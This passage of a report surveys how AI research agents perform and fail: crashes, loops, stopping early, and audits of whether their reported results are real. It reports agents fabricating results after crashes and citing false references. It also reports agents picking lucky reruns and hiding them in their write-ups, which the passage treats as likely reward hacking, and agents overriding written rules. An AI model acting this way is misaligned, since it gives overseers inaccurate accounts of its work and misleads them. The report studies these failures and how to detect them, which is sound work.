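Dishonesty was not among the main problems. The agents started with claims that would have been easier to publish and gave them up when the experiments failed. Subagents invented or misrepresented results five times, but the main agent had been told to check their work and caught every case. Some collaborators thought that settling early on a negative result was close to reward hacking. The team disagreed, because the agents had not tried to win a high score with a false claim.

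The AI referees never accepted a draft. Both papers deserved rejection, so a referee that rejected everything would have looked just as accurate, and the results don't show whether these referees can tell good research from bad. If they can, developers could use their verdicts to train better agents, and progress might be quick.

### The same question with GPT-5.6 Sol

To find out whether OpenClaw or Opus 4.8 was responsible, the team gave the TabPFN question to GPT-5.6 Sol in OpenAI's Codex. Codex reread the instructions on every turn. If the agent stopped with time and money left, an outer loop had another copy of the model review the paper and then sent the agent back to work.

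This agent could not stop early, but it managed its money no better. It spent the $3,000 in just over two days, with nearly 100 hours left. It used most of that time to try out hypotheses, and began to test its preferred solution at a larger scale only when most of the budget was gone. It had a few hundred dollars left for the writing, enough for only a couple of revisions. The draft had badly formatted figures and no appendices.

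Kirgis and colleagues again found that the experiments were too small and that the draft contributed nothing new. This is their own reading, and the paper includes no review of this draft by Nguyen. The agent improved on the earlier runs in one respect, by finding and using a dataset with a real change in the data. It also recorded its hypotheses in advance and reported a negative result.

### What the coauthors had predicted

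In a survey before the runs, twelve of the collaborators estimated the chance that a paper would get at least a weak accept. They knew the scaffold but not the research questions. Their median estimate was 30 percent, though one estimated 95 percent.

| Event | Coauthors who expected it | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Shortcuts that a skilled researcher would avoid | 10 of 12 | Yes |
| A loop of errors the agent can't resolve | 9 of 11 | No |
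| Selective reporting of results | 7 of 11 | No sign in the logs |
| Obvious formatting mistakes | 7 of 11 | Yes |
| Invented results | 6 of 11 | Only by subagents, and corrected |

The coauthors were too pessimistic about the engineering and, to a lesser extent, about honesty. Seven of the twelve correctly named creativity and judgment as the most likely cause of failure. Two rejections can't confirm the survey's 30 percent estimate, since they would also be unsurprising if the true figure were 10 or 50 percent.

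They also gave a median 60 percent chance that the agents would meet a more moderate standard, which was to produce a novel and defensible answer to the question or one that impressed the reviewer. MINT Lab's *Evaluations and Measurement* (2026) counts this forecast as borne out because the agents produced minor findings that interested the original authors. That is generous, since Nguyen's review describes neither kind of answer.

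### Objections and replies

The reviewers knew that an AI system had written the papers, and they had already answered the same questions themselves. Africa's review remarks that the agent's paper "misses the point of our paper", so Africa was clearly comparing the two. The original authors were also not independent of the study, since Africa and Nguyen are among its coauthors and Stephan Rabanser, a member of the core team, is an author of the original TabPFN paper. Kirgis and colleagues reply that the papers were unambiguously poor, and they invite other experts to judge them. So far outsiders can do this only for the Personas paper, because the TabPFN work is still unpublished. The AI referees had no answer of their own to defend and raised many of the same objections, which is better evidence against bias.

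Two papers are a very small sample. Even with the trial runs and the Codex run, the study has five runs on two questions, both in empirical machine learning. The team accepts this limit because it allowed detailed grading, and points out that the failures were similar in every run. The two rejections are therefore unlikely to be bad luck, but the results may not carry over to other kinds of research. More incremental questions, for instance, may need less creativity.

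The agents had to produce a paper and could not report failure. This may have pushed the TabPFN agent towards its negative-results paper. Kirgis and colleagues concede this, but think that a human researcher with the same instructions would have tried something else while there was still time and money.

The objection about the scaffold is harder to dismiss. OpenClaw crashed because of a conflict with the way Anthropic's models sign their reasoning. The team's patch reset the session after each crash, so the agent had to continue from its project files without the context it had built up. There were 14 resets in the TabPFN run and five in the Personas run. The team replies that the run with more resets didn't go worse in other ways, but with one run per question that is weak evidence, and lost context could well have contributed to the instruction drift. The Codex run is stronger evidence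 against the objection because it did not use OpenClaw, though the team spent less effort tuning the scaffold it did use. The team had also tried having a stronger model improve the OpenClaw scaffold, with little success. OpenClaw could at least handle long engineering projects, since an agent with a similar set-up had already built an iPhone app and got it into Apple's App Store.

A reader made a related criticism in a comment on the study's announcement in AI as Normal Technology, the newsletter Kapoor writes with Arvind Narayanan. Managing a budget, deciding when to stop exploring and calling in reviewers may depend as much on the scaffold as on the model. If a later system does better, readers will need to know which of the two improved. Chen, Rabanser and colleagues acknowledge in *Emerging trends in AI agent evaluation* that evaluators find it harder to attribute an agent's performance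 to its parts.

The original authors also spent much longer than six days and used far more GPU time for their training runs. But each agent had to answer only one question from its paper, and neither Opus run used up its budget. The reviewers objected mainly to the choice of experiments. As the team argues, more time would probably have produced longer papers with the same faults. More reasoning per step might help, because the model wrote worse and only skimmed the literature in the trial runs, when it did not reason at length before acting.

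The team could not test Anthropic's strongest model, Claude Fable 5, because Anthropic had deliberately limited its abilities in frontier AI research. The omission matters because the stronger models in Prime Intellect's speedrun reran experiments with doubtful results and went back to failed ideas, as the agents here should have done. But the speedrun gave them a score after every attempt, so it doesn't show that they would do the same on an open question.

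Finally, some members of the core team are known for doubting that AI systems will soon improve themselves into a runaway superintelligence. The team discloses this and accepts that it could have affected the study's design and how they read the logs. To limit the effect, they refined the scaffold in trial runs, gave the agents generous budgets, and included coauthors with other views. For later rounds, they want "adversarial collaborators" on the core team. They also leave open whether the skills they tested are necessary for faster AI progress, which might come largely from work on scored tasks.

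### Newer models on open questions

Kirgis and colleagues plan to repeat the evaluation on more papers with GPT-5.6 Sol, Opus 5 and Fable 5, but do not seem to have published results yet. Other groups have tested newer models in different ways, and *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen, 2026) answers its title question with an early "No".

Researchers at Carnegie Mellon University gave nine agents, including Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra, 15 open problems in fields such as plasma physics and computational chemistry. Specialists from US national laboratories set the problems, and the agents had no time limit. Inc. Russia reports that none of the 135 resulting papers met all the conditions of the original research. The agents often documented a problem without solving it. Longer runs did not produce better papers, and Astra, which did best, worked for a median of 1.3 hours.

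These results are worse than those of the shadow evaluations on scientific integrity. About 114 of the papers failed an integrity check, usually because they described work the agents had not done. Astra's first place is also less convincing because Astra was the judge. The human scientists agreed with its verdicts on scientific quality only about two-thirds of the time.

*Letting AI Formulate the Research Question* (2026) also lets agents choose the question. Two AI reviewers, Gemini 4 Argon and Muse Wonder, gave the five resulting papers average scores of 5.4 and 4.1 out of 10. Gemini considered all five good enough for a workshop, while Muse recommended rejection in two of its ten reviews. Both rated the papers higher for correctness (4.4 and 3.8 out of 5) than for novelty (3.0 and 2.2). In 19 of the 20 reviews, they judged that a reader could have partly predicted the main answer from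 the experiment's design.

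## Keeping a long run from crashing, looping or stopping early

A long run can fail for reasons unrelated to the research. Suppose a run has 100 independent steps, each with a 98 percent chance of success, and a single failure ends the run. The chance that it finishes is 0.98¹⁰⁰, or about 13 percent.

Real agents do better than this because they can read an error message and try again. If an agent retries every failed step once, a step fails for good only 0.02² = 0.04 percent of the time, and the run succeeds with probability 0.9996¹⁰⁰ ≈ 96 percent. But retrying doesn't fix some failures, such as a missing permission. If these make up a fifth of all failures and the agent eventually gets past the rest, the run's chance of success is 0.996¹⁰⁰ ≈ 67 percent. The result depends much more on how many failures the agent cannot notice or repair than on how many occur.

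*Argus* (2026) describes a system that wrote six papers in six fields. All six runs produced a finished submission, but none did so in one pass. The agents often had to return to an earlier stage or restart in a new session.

The simple model can also be too optimistic, because it assumes that a step is as likely to succeed in a long run as on its own. In *A case study of evaluating AI agents on a neuroscience data-to-discovery pipeline*, Horstmann, Lin and colleagues (2026) had agents analyse videos of fruit flies whose neurons had been stimulated with light. The analysis has seven stages, from tracking the flies to statistical tests. Agents that usually passed a stage as a separate task often failed it when doing the whole analysis, even if the stage was graded independently of earlier results. In the whole analysis, nearly half of the model files that agents submitted for two of the stages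 broke format rules stated in the prompt, although agents had followed the same rules in the separate tasks.

### How failures appear in the logs

In *FIRE-Bench*, Wang, Bai and colleagues (2026) classified the failures of research agents by reading the agents' logs. Their benchmark gives an agent a question from a published paper, withholds the experimental design and conclusion, and then compares the agent's findings with the paper's. The best of four agents, Claude Code with Claude Sonnet 4, scored 46.7 out of 100 in tests run mostly in August 2025. Scores varied widely between repeats of the same task.

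For each finding that an agent missed, a language model proposed one of 12 causes and the researchers checked its choice. Three concern how the agent carried out the experiment. "Laziness" means running it on only a few samples, an "endless loop" means never finishing, and "premature termination" means stopping once the scripts exist but before running them. Others are system errors, such as a missing access key or a timeout.

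Most of the failures came from bad planning and wrong conclusions rather than operational problems, but most of these runs took less than an hour. On a set of heavier tasks about neural networks, the main problems were implementation and execution. When both used GPT-5, OpenHands, an open-source scaffold, exceeded a 60-minute limit on three of the five tasks, while Codex finished the same tasks in time.

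For runs of many hours, it helps to sort operational failures by what someone reading the log would see:

| Failure | Sign in the log | Main remedies |
|---|---|---|
| Crash | An error message, or a log that simply ends | Checks before the run, saved states, watchdog timers |
| Endless retries | The same action or error over and over | Retry limits, a fresh agent |
| Killing a healthy job | A stop command while training is going normally | A visible clock, time gates |
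| Stopping early | A final report with much of the budget left | Automatic prompts to continue, an outside program that holds the budget |
| Plateau | Changes in the score no larger than its noise | A second agent or a person who suggests a new direction |
| Forgetting | An action that earlier instructions or notes rule out | Notes outside the context, rules enforced by code |

### Three company deployments

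The most detailed evidence on remedies comes from engineers at Amazon, Meta and LinkedIn, who have described agents doing scored work on the companies' own models.

*AutoResearch at Production Scale* (Chandran, Kim and colleagues, 2026) describes running the autoresearch loop on book recommendations at Amazon for twelve weeks. System A represents each book by 128 numbers, so that books likely to interest the same customer are close together. Its score, Recall@6, is how often a customer's next purchase is among the six closest books. The agent rewrites System A's entire training script, and a trial takes 9 to 19 hours on several GPUs. For System B, which sorts books into clusters within clusters, the agent changes only the settings and the network design, and a trial takes 6 to 52 minutes on one GPU. A System A trial costs about 760 times as much as a System B trial.

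In *Auto-RecSys* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026), Meta's agents take ideas for recommendation models from proposal to analysis. Training can take days, so the agents work on several ideas in parallel on different servers.

*Agent Stack for ML Training Lifecycle* (Ray, Tang and colleagues, 2026) describes two systems at LinkedIn. AutoTorch builds models in PyTorch, a machine-learning library, mostly to replace models written for older software. AutoResearch, which LinkedIn developed independently of Karpathy's project, looks for improvements to a model that already works.

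| Deployment | Amount of work | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Amazon, System A | Over 60 trials | Recall@6 rose from 3.79% to 6.90% |
| Amazon, System B | Over 150 trials | Similarity within clusters rose from 0.348 to 0.735 |
| Meta | 31 trials on one model | Operational repairs per trial fell from 4.0 to 0.5 |
| LinkedIn, AutoTorch | 115 runs | 92 finished, and 77 of those met the quality target |
| LinkedIn, AutoResearch | 100 models | 28 improved on held-out data |

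The Amazon and LinkedIn gains are on stored data. Neither company has yet reported whether customers benefit.

### Crashes

Faults in the computing environment ruined 18 percent of System A's trials. In one case, a programming error caused a job meant for several GPUs to run on only one for more than ten hours. The agent has no model of the hardware, as Chandran and colleagues put it, so it writes code that looks correct but runs out of memory or leaves most of the machine idle.

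Their remedy is the Code Fixer, an agent that reads each training script before it runs and rewrites the faulty parts. On its first use, it corrected 14 errors in one pass, including three in the use of multiple GPUs and four that could have exhausted the memory. It replaced a reviewer that described errors for the main agent to fix. That arrangement failed because the reviewer returned unreadable messages 14 times in a row, and the main agent put the same forbidden file operation back into its code six times. Since the change, the team has lost no trials to communication failures between agents. The 18 percent covers the whole campaign, though, so it does not show how much the Code Fixer reduced other crashes.

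Such a check is worth running only if trials are long. If 18 percent of trials crash and the check prevents them all, it saves an average of 0.18 × 14 ≈ 2.5 hours on a 14-hour trial, but only about five minutes on a half-hour trial. System B therefore has no Code Fixer. When a change makes the program run out of memory, the scaffold restores the previous version. This happened in 4 of 21 trials in one run.

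A short test run is another way to catch errors early. AutoTorch first trains each new model for 30 steps on one GPU with a sample of the data, checking that the loss falls and the numbers stay finite. If a check fails, the agent gets the diagnosis and repairs the code. Full training starts only after an engineer has approved the design. The median model needed four rounds of writing, testing and repair, and a tenth of the models needed ten or more. AutoTorch's completion rate was 80 percent, but it would be far lower if only first attempts counted.

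Sometimes the scaffold or its environment is at fault rather than the model. LinkedIn's AutoResearch has a "self-repairing harness" for such cases. The agent reads the error logs, finds the cause and proposes a change to the scaffold's code. Engineers review the change and run the usual tests before accepting it, and the agent records the repair for later runs. Ray and colleagues do not measure how much the self-repair feature contributes.

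Crashes do less harm if the agent's work is saved. *InnovatorBench* (Wu, Fu and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark of 20 scored tasks in language-model research, saves snapshots of the agent's context, files and remaining time, and the agent can resume from any of them. Meta stores the state of each experiment in shared files that every server can read, and records every action in a log. In one case, an agent had just finished writing its code when the company's reservation on the server expired. Another agent on a different server read the log, fetched the draft code from the review system, tested it and started the training without help. Only fixed scripts may write to the state files, because a single wrong entry from a language model could corrupt a whole experiment.

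A watchdog timer is a program that catches silent crashes by regularly checking whether a job is still making progress, and restarting it or raising an alarm if not. Meta used agents as watchdogs, but they kept failing after three to five hours because each check added text to the agent's context until it exceeded the model's input limit. The main agent found the cause and wrote a replacement in which a scheduler starts a fresh agent for every check, so text from earlier checks doesn't accumulate.

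Agents can also cause their own crashes. In 2 of 27 trials in the fly study, Claude Code tried to stop a program by name, but the name pattern also matched Claude Code itself, so the command ended Claude Code's session. Stopping the program by its process number would avoid this. So would running the agent on a separate machine from its jobs, as LinkedIn does with its GPU training.

### Endless retries

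One System B run lost eleven trials in a row because the agent had made the batches ten times larger and the evaluator could not process them within its ten-minute limit. The agent kept submitting new versions until a person stepped in. A rule that alerts someone after three identical failures would have saved eight of the eleven trials. Watchdog timers can also cause failures, as the time limit did here.

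A low retry limit makes sense because each failed retry makes it more likely that the error is permanent. Suppose half of all errors are permanent and the other half are temporary, with a 50 percent chance that each retry resolves a temporary error. A temporary error would then have a 0.5⁴ ≈ 6 percent chance of persisting through four retries. After four failures, the probability that the error is permanent has therefore risen from 50 percent to 1/(1 + 0.0625) ≈ 94 percent, and a fifth retry would almost certainly fail.

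The limit only stops the waste, so the agent also needs another approach to try. One of Meta's experiments failed four times at the step that publishes a trained model. The agent then switched to a procedure that skips this step, and the next run worked. If LinkedIn's system needs a person's help, it pauses the task, releases its GPUs and sends the team a chat message.

Loops can also form when nothing is wrong. Wu and colleagues found that once training had started, GPT-5 began issuing actions in rapid succession, which ended its runs early. It did this even though their platform has a "sleep" action for such waits. Claude Sonnet 4 paused correctly during training. Both models are from 2025, so newer ones may behave differently. In 5 of 42 trials in the fly study, the command line stopped responding for a time, and agents using a scaffold called Terminus-2 wrote large amounts of text repeating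 that they were stuck.

A fresh agent can help because the old one reads its own failed attempts at every step and may keep imitating them. The fresh agent needs a short note on what has failed, or it may repeat those attempts. None of these deployments included a comparison between a fresh agent and one that continued, so the size of the benefit is unknown.

### Killing healthy jobs

Agents can mistake a program's reported processor time for the time that has passed. A program that keeps 16 processor cores busy for one hour uses 16 hours of processor time. In four cases, Horstmann and colleagues saw an agent stop its training run after claiming that it had lasted 13 to 42 times longer than it had.

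Other agents read the clock correctly but still stopped training early. One agent in the same study ended a training run after three passes through the data because the results had "plateaued". When its next method did worse at first, the agent let the training continue. In *InnovatorBench*, an agent with about 21 hours left stopped a training run that needed about 10 hours so that it could look for a faster option, and its result suffered.

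A scaffold can prevent the first mistake by showing the agent how long each job has really been running. This would not have helped the impatient agents, who would have needed a time gate, a rule in the scaffold that blocks an action until a set time. The gate could prevent the agent from stopping a job before its planned end unless the job has crashed or its loss is no longer a finite number, but some hopeless runs would then continue to the end. Autoresearch avoids this problem by running five-minute trials, but a model that needs 15 hours of training would show little in that time.

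Agents can also start a long job in the background and work on another stage in the meantime, as they did in six of the twelve runs of the whole fly analysis. All six used Claude Code. In the six Codex runs, the agent waited for each job to finish, so this behavior seems to depend on the scaffold or the model.

### Stopping before the budget is spent

A run that stops early can miss its best result, which on long tasks can take many hours to reach. Average scores kept rising for more than 11 hours on *InnovatorBench*, but levelled off after about 1.75 hours on PaperBench, a benchmark for reproducing published papers.

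In the shadow evaluations, neither a time gate on writing nor an automatic prompt to continue was enough to produce a good paper. More time helps mainly when the agent can tell whether its work is improving. In one stage of the fly study, agents trained a model to find points on a fly's body and could measure their progress with labeled examples. Every run with more than one version improved from the first version to the last, and 9 of 11 submitted their best version. In another stage, agents had to track whole flies without labeled examples. In six of the eight runs with several versions, the agent submitted something worse than its best, and in four the final version was worse than the first. The agents often looked at images of their results but missed or dismissed obvious errors.

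In LinkedIn's AutoResearch, an ordinary program decides when to stop, rather than the agent. The program runs outside the agent's session and keeps the time budget and the history of trials. It usually runs up to four trials at once, waits for all of them to finish, keeps the best version and starts the next round. The search ends when the budget runs out or the results meet a criterion set beforehand, usually after 48 to 72 hours. Waiting for the slowest trial leaves some GPU capacity unused, but every trial in a round starts from the same version, so the comparison is fair.

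The same principle works against what Wang and colleagues call laziness and premature termination. Before it accepts a task as finished, a program can check that the result files exist and contain the planned number of samples, without judging the quality of the research.

### Plateaus

An agent on a plateau keeps making changes, but they no longer make a real difference. On System B, one agent spent five trials on variations of one design, which all scored within 0.008 of each other. Another tried ten versions of an extra loss term with almost no effect.

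Amazon's remedy for System A is the Criticizer, an agent that acts only when the best score has risen by less than 8 percent over the last five trials. It then writes two to five sentences suggesting a different direction, and the main agent turns them into code. The Criticizer reacted to noise with a three-trial window and intervened too late with an eight-trial window. At a score of 5.48 percent, the 8 percent threshold is 0.44 percentage points, which is more than the 0.28 points by which scores typically vary between evaluation dates.

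In the most successful case, the agent had been combining compressed data about each book with little progress. The Criticizer told it that the problem lay in the input data and that it should describe each book by the books people buy with it. Recall@6 rose from 5.48 to 5.98 percent in three trials. The whole campaign went as follows:

| Set-up | Best Recall@6 |
|---|---|
| Four weeks of work by engineers | 3.79% |
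| Agent that changes settings and network design | 3.73% |
| Agent that rewrites the code | 4.17% |
| The same, with the Code Fixer | 5.48% |
| The same, with the Code Fixer and the Criticizer | 6.90% |

Chandran and colleagues argue that the added agents caused the later gains, since the single agent had stalled at 4.17 percent however many trials it ran. But they added the agents one after another in a single campaign, so each new set-up also inherited all earlier findings, which they acknowledge could explain part of the improvement. The last figure also overstates typical performance, because it comes from the best of 11 evaluation dates, and the same model averaged 6.18 percent. If 5.48 percent is a typical score for the earlier version, using that average halves the gain from the final step.

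People provided the new directions for System B, and not all of them worked. The agent made the largest gain by itself, raising the score from 0.348 to 0.691. The researchers then had it use only the content of the books, and the score fell from 0.692 to 0.633. After they added data on customer behaviour, the score reached 0.735.

The main agent on System A also found one new direction without help. Engineers had left out the 83 percent of books that had no record of being bought together with another book. While testing an unrelated change, the agent saw from the data statistics that these books were missing and added a method that places them using only their text. The system then covered 5.8 times as many books.

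Choosing trials better may delay a plateau. *Rehearse* (2026) reports that late in a search, agents get worse at picking the most promising of several candidate changes, even though good candidates remain. It has the agent compare the candidates with records of similar past attempts before running anything. Over 4,000 training runs in three autoresearch loops, this led to better final results for the same number of runs.

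Some plateaus can't be fixed within the search. In 15 runs, no version of System B met all three of its quality targets. The researchers concluded that the targets conflict and decided to fix the clusters afterwards with a separate program. The agent would have kept searching because it treated the targets as fixed.

### Forgotten instructions

Agents lose track of their own earlier actions as well as their instructions. In one *InnovatorBench* run, the agent started a program that occupied a GPU, forgot about it, and 55 steps later launched a training job that needed every GPU on the machine. The job ran out of memory. The benchmark's scaffold summarizes the older half of the context whenever the model's context limit is near. Qwen3-32B, the model with the smallest limit, often left important information out of its summaries and scored zero on every task.

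Notes in a file outside the context survive both a summary and a restart, but the agent does not always follow them. System B's agent had instructions not to try 100 passes through the data again because that caused overfitting. It tried at least six more times over several runs, each time giving a reason why the situation was now different. The scaffold should enforce any rule that has no exceptions. A few lines of code that reject any setting above a maximum would have prevented these trials.

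Meta has the best evidence that notes can help. For each model, Meta's agents maintain a "playbook", a text file that they read at the start of every session. It lists the important files, the exact test command, the hardware settings and the steps that have worked. It also lists dead ends, each with its cause and remedy, often worded as a "DO NOT" instruction. After each trial, the agent reviews its log and updates the file. A person helps write the first playbook, and the agents reuse its structure for other models.

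Li and colleagues followed 31 trials on one model and counted "major fixes", meaning logged steps spent recovering from operational failures, such as a failed job or a wrong hardware setting. They did not count steps spent debugging new ideas.

| Trials | Situation | Major fixes per trial |
|---|---|---|
| 1–4 | New playbook | 4.0 |
| 5–20 | Playbook grows | 1.3 |
| 21–25 | The model and its software change | Back to about the first level |
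| 26–31 | Playbook updated | 0.5 |

The zero-fix rate, the share of trials that needed no such repair, reached five out of six in the last phase. The other trial needed fixes because of a new kind of software error that no earlier note could have prevented. Six trials are too few to establish a rate, and this result is compatible with a true value anywhere from about 36 to nearly 100 percent.

Meta did not run the same trials without the playbook, so other improvements may have contributed. But the pattern of errors supports the team's explanation. Each type of failure appeared in one or two phases and disappeared once the playbook had a remedy for it, and the number of failures jumped when a software change left the playbook's notes out of date. Nothing checks new entries before they go into the playbook, and the team suggests at least testing whether they contradict methods that already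 work.

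## Checking whether the reported results are real

An agent can finish a run without crashing and still report a gain that does not exist. This can happen in seven common ways, most of which can occur on open research questions as well as on scored tasks.

| Why the claim is false | Example | How to find out |
|---|---|---|
| Invented data | Training crashes and the agent fills the results table with plausible numbers | Compare every number with the output files |
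| A bug | The scoring code skips the questions the model failed to answer | Read the code and run it again |
| Leakage | Test questions appear in the training data | Search the training data for them |
| A gamed measure | In a speed contest, the agent moves slow work to before the timer starts | Ask what each change has to do with the purpose of the measure |
| Selection among lucky runs | The agent trains the same program 20 times and reports the best score | Count the runs and train again with fresh seeds |
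| An unfair baseline | The new method gets longer training or more tuning than the old one | Give both the same time and tuning |
| An old method presented as new | The agent gives a published technique another name | Search the literature and the agent's own log |

Most of these problems can happen without intent to deceive. *Beyond the Text* (2026) points out that agents keep revising their text, code and settings, so the three can stop matching, and the paper can end up describing an experiment that nobody ran. When an agent presents an old method as new, the measured gain may still be real.

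### Invented results

*MLR-Bench* (Chen, Xiong and colleagues, 2025) collected 201 open research tasks from workshops at three machine-learning conferences. Claude Code with Claude 3.7 Sonnet carried out the experiments for ten of the tasks, and in eight of them the reported results came from synthetic or placeholder data. With only ten tasks, the true rate could be anywhere from about 44 to 97 percent.

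In the logs, fabrication usually began when a program crashed or a software package was missing. Instead of reporting the failure, the agent made up the missing results, even when it had been explicitly told not to fabricate anything.

Ten experienced conference reviewers also read papers from the benchmark. They noticed some fabrications from the text alone, such as a score of 0.65 where random sampling should have given about 0.5. The AI judges, which could also read the code and logs, found more.

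Chen and colleagues had AI judges compare papers from their own system, in which Claude Code ran the experiments, with papers from version 2 of The AI Scientist, which ran on o4-mini. The judges disagreed about which system's papers were sounder. The Gemini judge gave The AI Scientist 5.0 out of 10 for soundness and Chen's system 2.0, while the Claude judge gave The AI Scientist 2.4 and Chen's system 5.6. The Claude judge may have favoured work by its own model family, though ten papers per system are too few to establish that. Human annotators then checked the evidence the judges had cited. They found that more than half of each system's papers contained faked results, and more than half described methods that the code did not implement.

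These models are now several generations old. *Autonomous Research Agents* (2026), a survey, cites another case from 2025, in which an agent falsely claimed success on all eight of its tasks. Written instructions did not help in that case either, and the false claims stopped only when the scaffold required evidence for each one.

### What reviewers missed without the code

*How Far Are We From True Auto-Research?* covers newer models. Its scaffold, ResearchArena, gives an agent a broad computer science topic and short guidelines, and leaves the rest to the agent. Three agents each made three attempts at each of 13 topics, producing 117 papers that cost about $9 each.

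Judged by the text alone, the papers looked respectable. The Stanford Agentic Reviewer gave Claude Code's papers an average of 5.45 out of 10, about the same as a typical human submission to ICLR 2025 (5.42). However, that tool hardly distinguishes good papers from bad ones. It scored accepted ICLR papers only 0.25 points above rejected ones, while the human reviewers' scores differed by 1.52. (The human scores had helped decide which papers got in, so they were bound to do better.)

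Three agents then reviewed each paper with read-only access to its code and logs, and their average scores were 0.4 to 0.9 points lower. They also followed different guidelines, so the access may not explain the whole drop. Finally, two of the study's authors checked every paper against its files. They found three main faults, which a reader of the text alone would mostly have missed:

- Fabricated results. The numbers or settings in the paper don't match the files, or its references are false.
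- Underpowered experiments. The agent used one small dataset, one model size or one random seed where the claim needed several.
- A mismatch between plan and execution. For example, the plan names a baseline that the agent never ran.

| Agent | Paper doesn't match files | False references | Underpowered | Plan not carried out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Codex with GPT-5.4 | 5% | 8% | 41% | 21% |
| Claude Code with Opus 4.6 | 31% | 36% | 26% | 18% |
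| Kimi Code with K2.5 | 77% | 72% | 82% | 33% |

A real paper cited with wrong details also counted as a false reference, so not all of these are inventions.

Kimi Code planned the most experiments, about 13 per paper, but spent the least time, and it often reported baselines it had never run. Codex planned fewer than six and described many of its papers as pilot studies. Its reports were therefore mostly honest, but two-fifths of them had too little evidence. None of the 117 papers was good enough for a leading conference. Faster hardware didn't help Codex, whose average score fell from 4.51 to 4.26 when it repeated eight of the topics on eight H100 GPUs.

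A larger study supports the finding that fabrication depends on the agent. *How Do Agents Fail on AutoResearch* (2026) examined 800 runs by eight combinations of scaffold and model. The main kinds of failure appeared in all eight, but fabrication rates varied substantially. An AI judge labelled the failures, and human experts checked a sample of 50 runs.

### The best of 20 identical runs

Even a report that contains only real numbers can be misleading. Suppose an agent trains the same unchanged program n times and reports the best score. If the scores follow a normal distribution with mean μ and standard deviation σ, the expected best score is

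μ + σ · ∫ x · n · φ(x) · Φ(x)ⁿ⁻¹ dx,

where φ is the density of the standard normal distribution and Φ(x) is the probability of a value below x. The factor Φ(x)ⁿ⁻¹ is the chance that all the other runs score lower. The integral comes to:

| Number of runs | 2 | 5 | 10 | 20 | 50 | 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expected best, in standard deviations above the mean | 0.56 | 1.16 | 1.54 | 1.87 | 2.25 | 2.51 |

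In an invented example, a model answers 60.0 percent of the test questions correctly on average, with a standard deviation of 0.8 points between seeds. The best of 20 runs has an expected score of 60.0 + 1.87 × 0.8 ≈ 61.5 percent, so an agent that picks that run can report a gain of 1.5 points without changing anything.

Training the program five more times with new seeds should remove this gain, because the expected average is again 60.0, with a standard error of 0.8/√5 ≈ 0.36. An average of 61.5 on the new runs would be about four standard errors above that, which is very unlikely to happen by chance.

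Testing the selected model on held-out questions, without retraining, removes only part of the gain. The 20 trained models' scores differ partly because a lucky starting point can lead to a better model, and partly because of which questions happened to be in the test. If each source accounts for half of the variance, the selected model should keep half of its gain on new questions, or about 0.75 points. That gain is real for someone who only wants to use that model, but training a new model with the supposedly better method would not be expected to reproduce it. A claim about a method therefore needs to be tested by retraining with new random seeds.

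Researchers could give the baseline 20 runs too and compare its best run with the agent's best. The luck from picking the best run then cancels out on average, but comparing the two averages from the same 40 runs is more than twice as precise.

Confirming a small real gain takes many runs. If scores have a standard deviation of 0.8 points across seeds, five seeds per method give an 80 percent chance of detecting a true gain of about 1.4 points at the usual 5 percent significance level. For the same chance of detecting a true gain of 0.5 points, each method needs 2 × (2.8 × 0.8/0.5)² ≈ 40 runs.

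### P-hacking

An agent can also get a lucky result by analysing a single experiment in many ways. P-hacking means trying different analyses until one is statistically significant. If there is no real effect, 20 independent comparisons at the 5 percent level have a 1 − 0.95²⁰ ≈ 64 percent chance of producing at least one significant result.

Agents make this easier, as Daley, Gorbachev and colleagues found at Meta in *Learnings and Pitfalls from AI-Assisted A/B Experimentation at Scale* (2026). Their agent helps staff interpret A/B tests, which show different versions of a product to randomly chosen groups of users. The language model decides which analyses to run, but ordinary code computes every number. A formal report goes out only if each table and figure comes from such a computation.

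This design keeps invented numbers out of the tables, but it did not prevent p-hacking. The agent suggested techniques such as removing the days with unfavourable readings in "a number of sessions", though the team gives no rate. Sometimes users prompted this, for example by asking whether any seven-day period was significant. An analyst's limited time used to restrict such searches, but the agent can check another metric or period in seconds.

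Meta now audits finished sessions for this kind of search. People may search anywhere when looking for a fault, but they should base product launch decisions on the metrics, success criteria and duration they fixed beforehand. Daley and colleagues studied product tests rather than model training, but a research agent can run one more comparison just as easily.

### InnovationEval as a worked audit

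InnovationEval, from the research organisation Epoch AI, shows how much of a claimed gain can disappear when people check it. An agent starts with a strong baseline and has to devise a new post-training method that scores better. A program can score the trained models, but a person has to judge whether the method is new. Owen reported the early results in October 2026. The human-designed method used for comparison is Self-Distillation Policy Optimization (SDPO), from a recent paper, which trains a model to learn from its own earlier mistakes. Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, which had never seen the paper, each got 3,000 GPU-hours and no internet access.

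Under generous scoring, Sol achieved 35 percent of SDPO's gain. But its method made training much slower. Comparing scores after the same number of training steps can favor a slower method, because the baseline could have done more steps in the same time. When Epoch compared scores after similar training times and excluded changes outside the scope of the task, Sol's share fell to 15 percent. That remaining gain seems to have come from earlier methods that Sol had access to. Fable 5's claimed improvement disappeared completely.

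Both agents had inflated their scores by repeating nearly identical training runs and keeping the good results, the same selection as in the example of 20 runs. Their logs show that they knew this would make a useless method look better. Fable 5 described its reruns as "purely to fish for better checkpoints" (saved copies of the model). In its write-up, it mentioned the reruns only in passing, and only for some of the measures. Sol left them out of its write-up. Owen thinks this was probably reward hacking but does not rule out confusion.

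The write-ups also exaggerated how new the methods were. They gave long descriptions of mechanisms that had little effect and barely acknowledged earlier work, although the agents' reasoning showed they had built on it. A reader could have checked every sentence against the code, found nothing directly untrue, and still been misled.

Epoch also tested models that knew the answer. GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1 came out after Epoch had built the task, and both showed signs of having memorised the SDPO paper. Astra got the highest score by partly reconstructing SDPO. It didn't mention SDPO in its account, though it had searched the starting code for the name. Fable 5.1 tried to implement SDPO, gave up after several failed experiments, and presented as its main contribution another change that added little to its score. In a separate experiment, Epoch gave Fable 5 the text of the paper. None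 of these attempts matched the original result, so the difficulty was not only in coming up with the idea.

The comparison uses only one paper, SDPO, whose method had succeeded. Many human teams presumably spent as much computation on post-training ideas that failed and were never published, so SDPO sets a higher standard than the average human project would. The models are also no longer the newest. According to Epoch AI's *Our latest work*, Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra led its capabilities index in November 2026.

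### A speed record with a real gain inside it

An audit can also confirm part of a claim. In the CIFAR speedrun, contestants try to train a network on one A100 GPU to 94 percent accuracy at classifying small images in the shortest time. In one test, Fable 5, Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 each had five runs without internet access, all starting from the record of 1.98 seconds.

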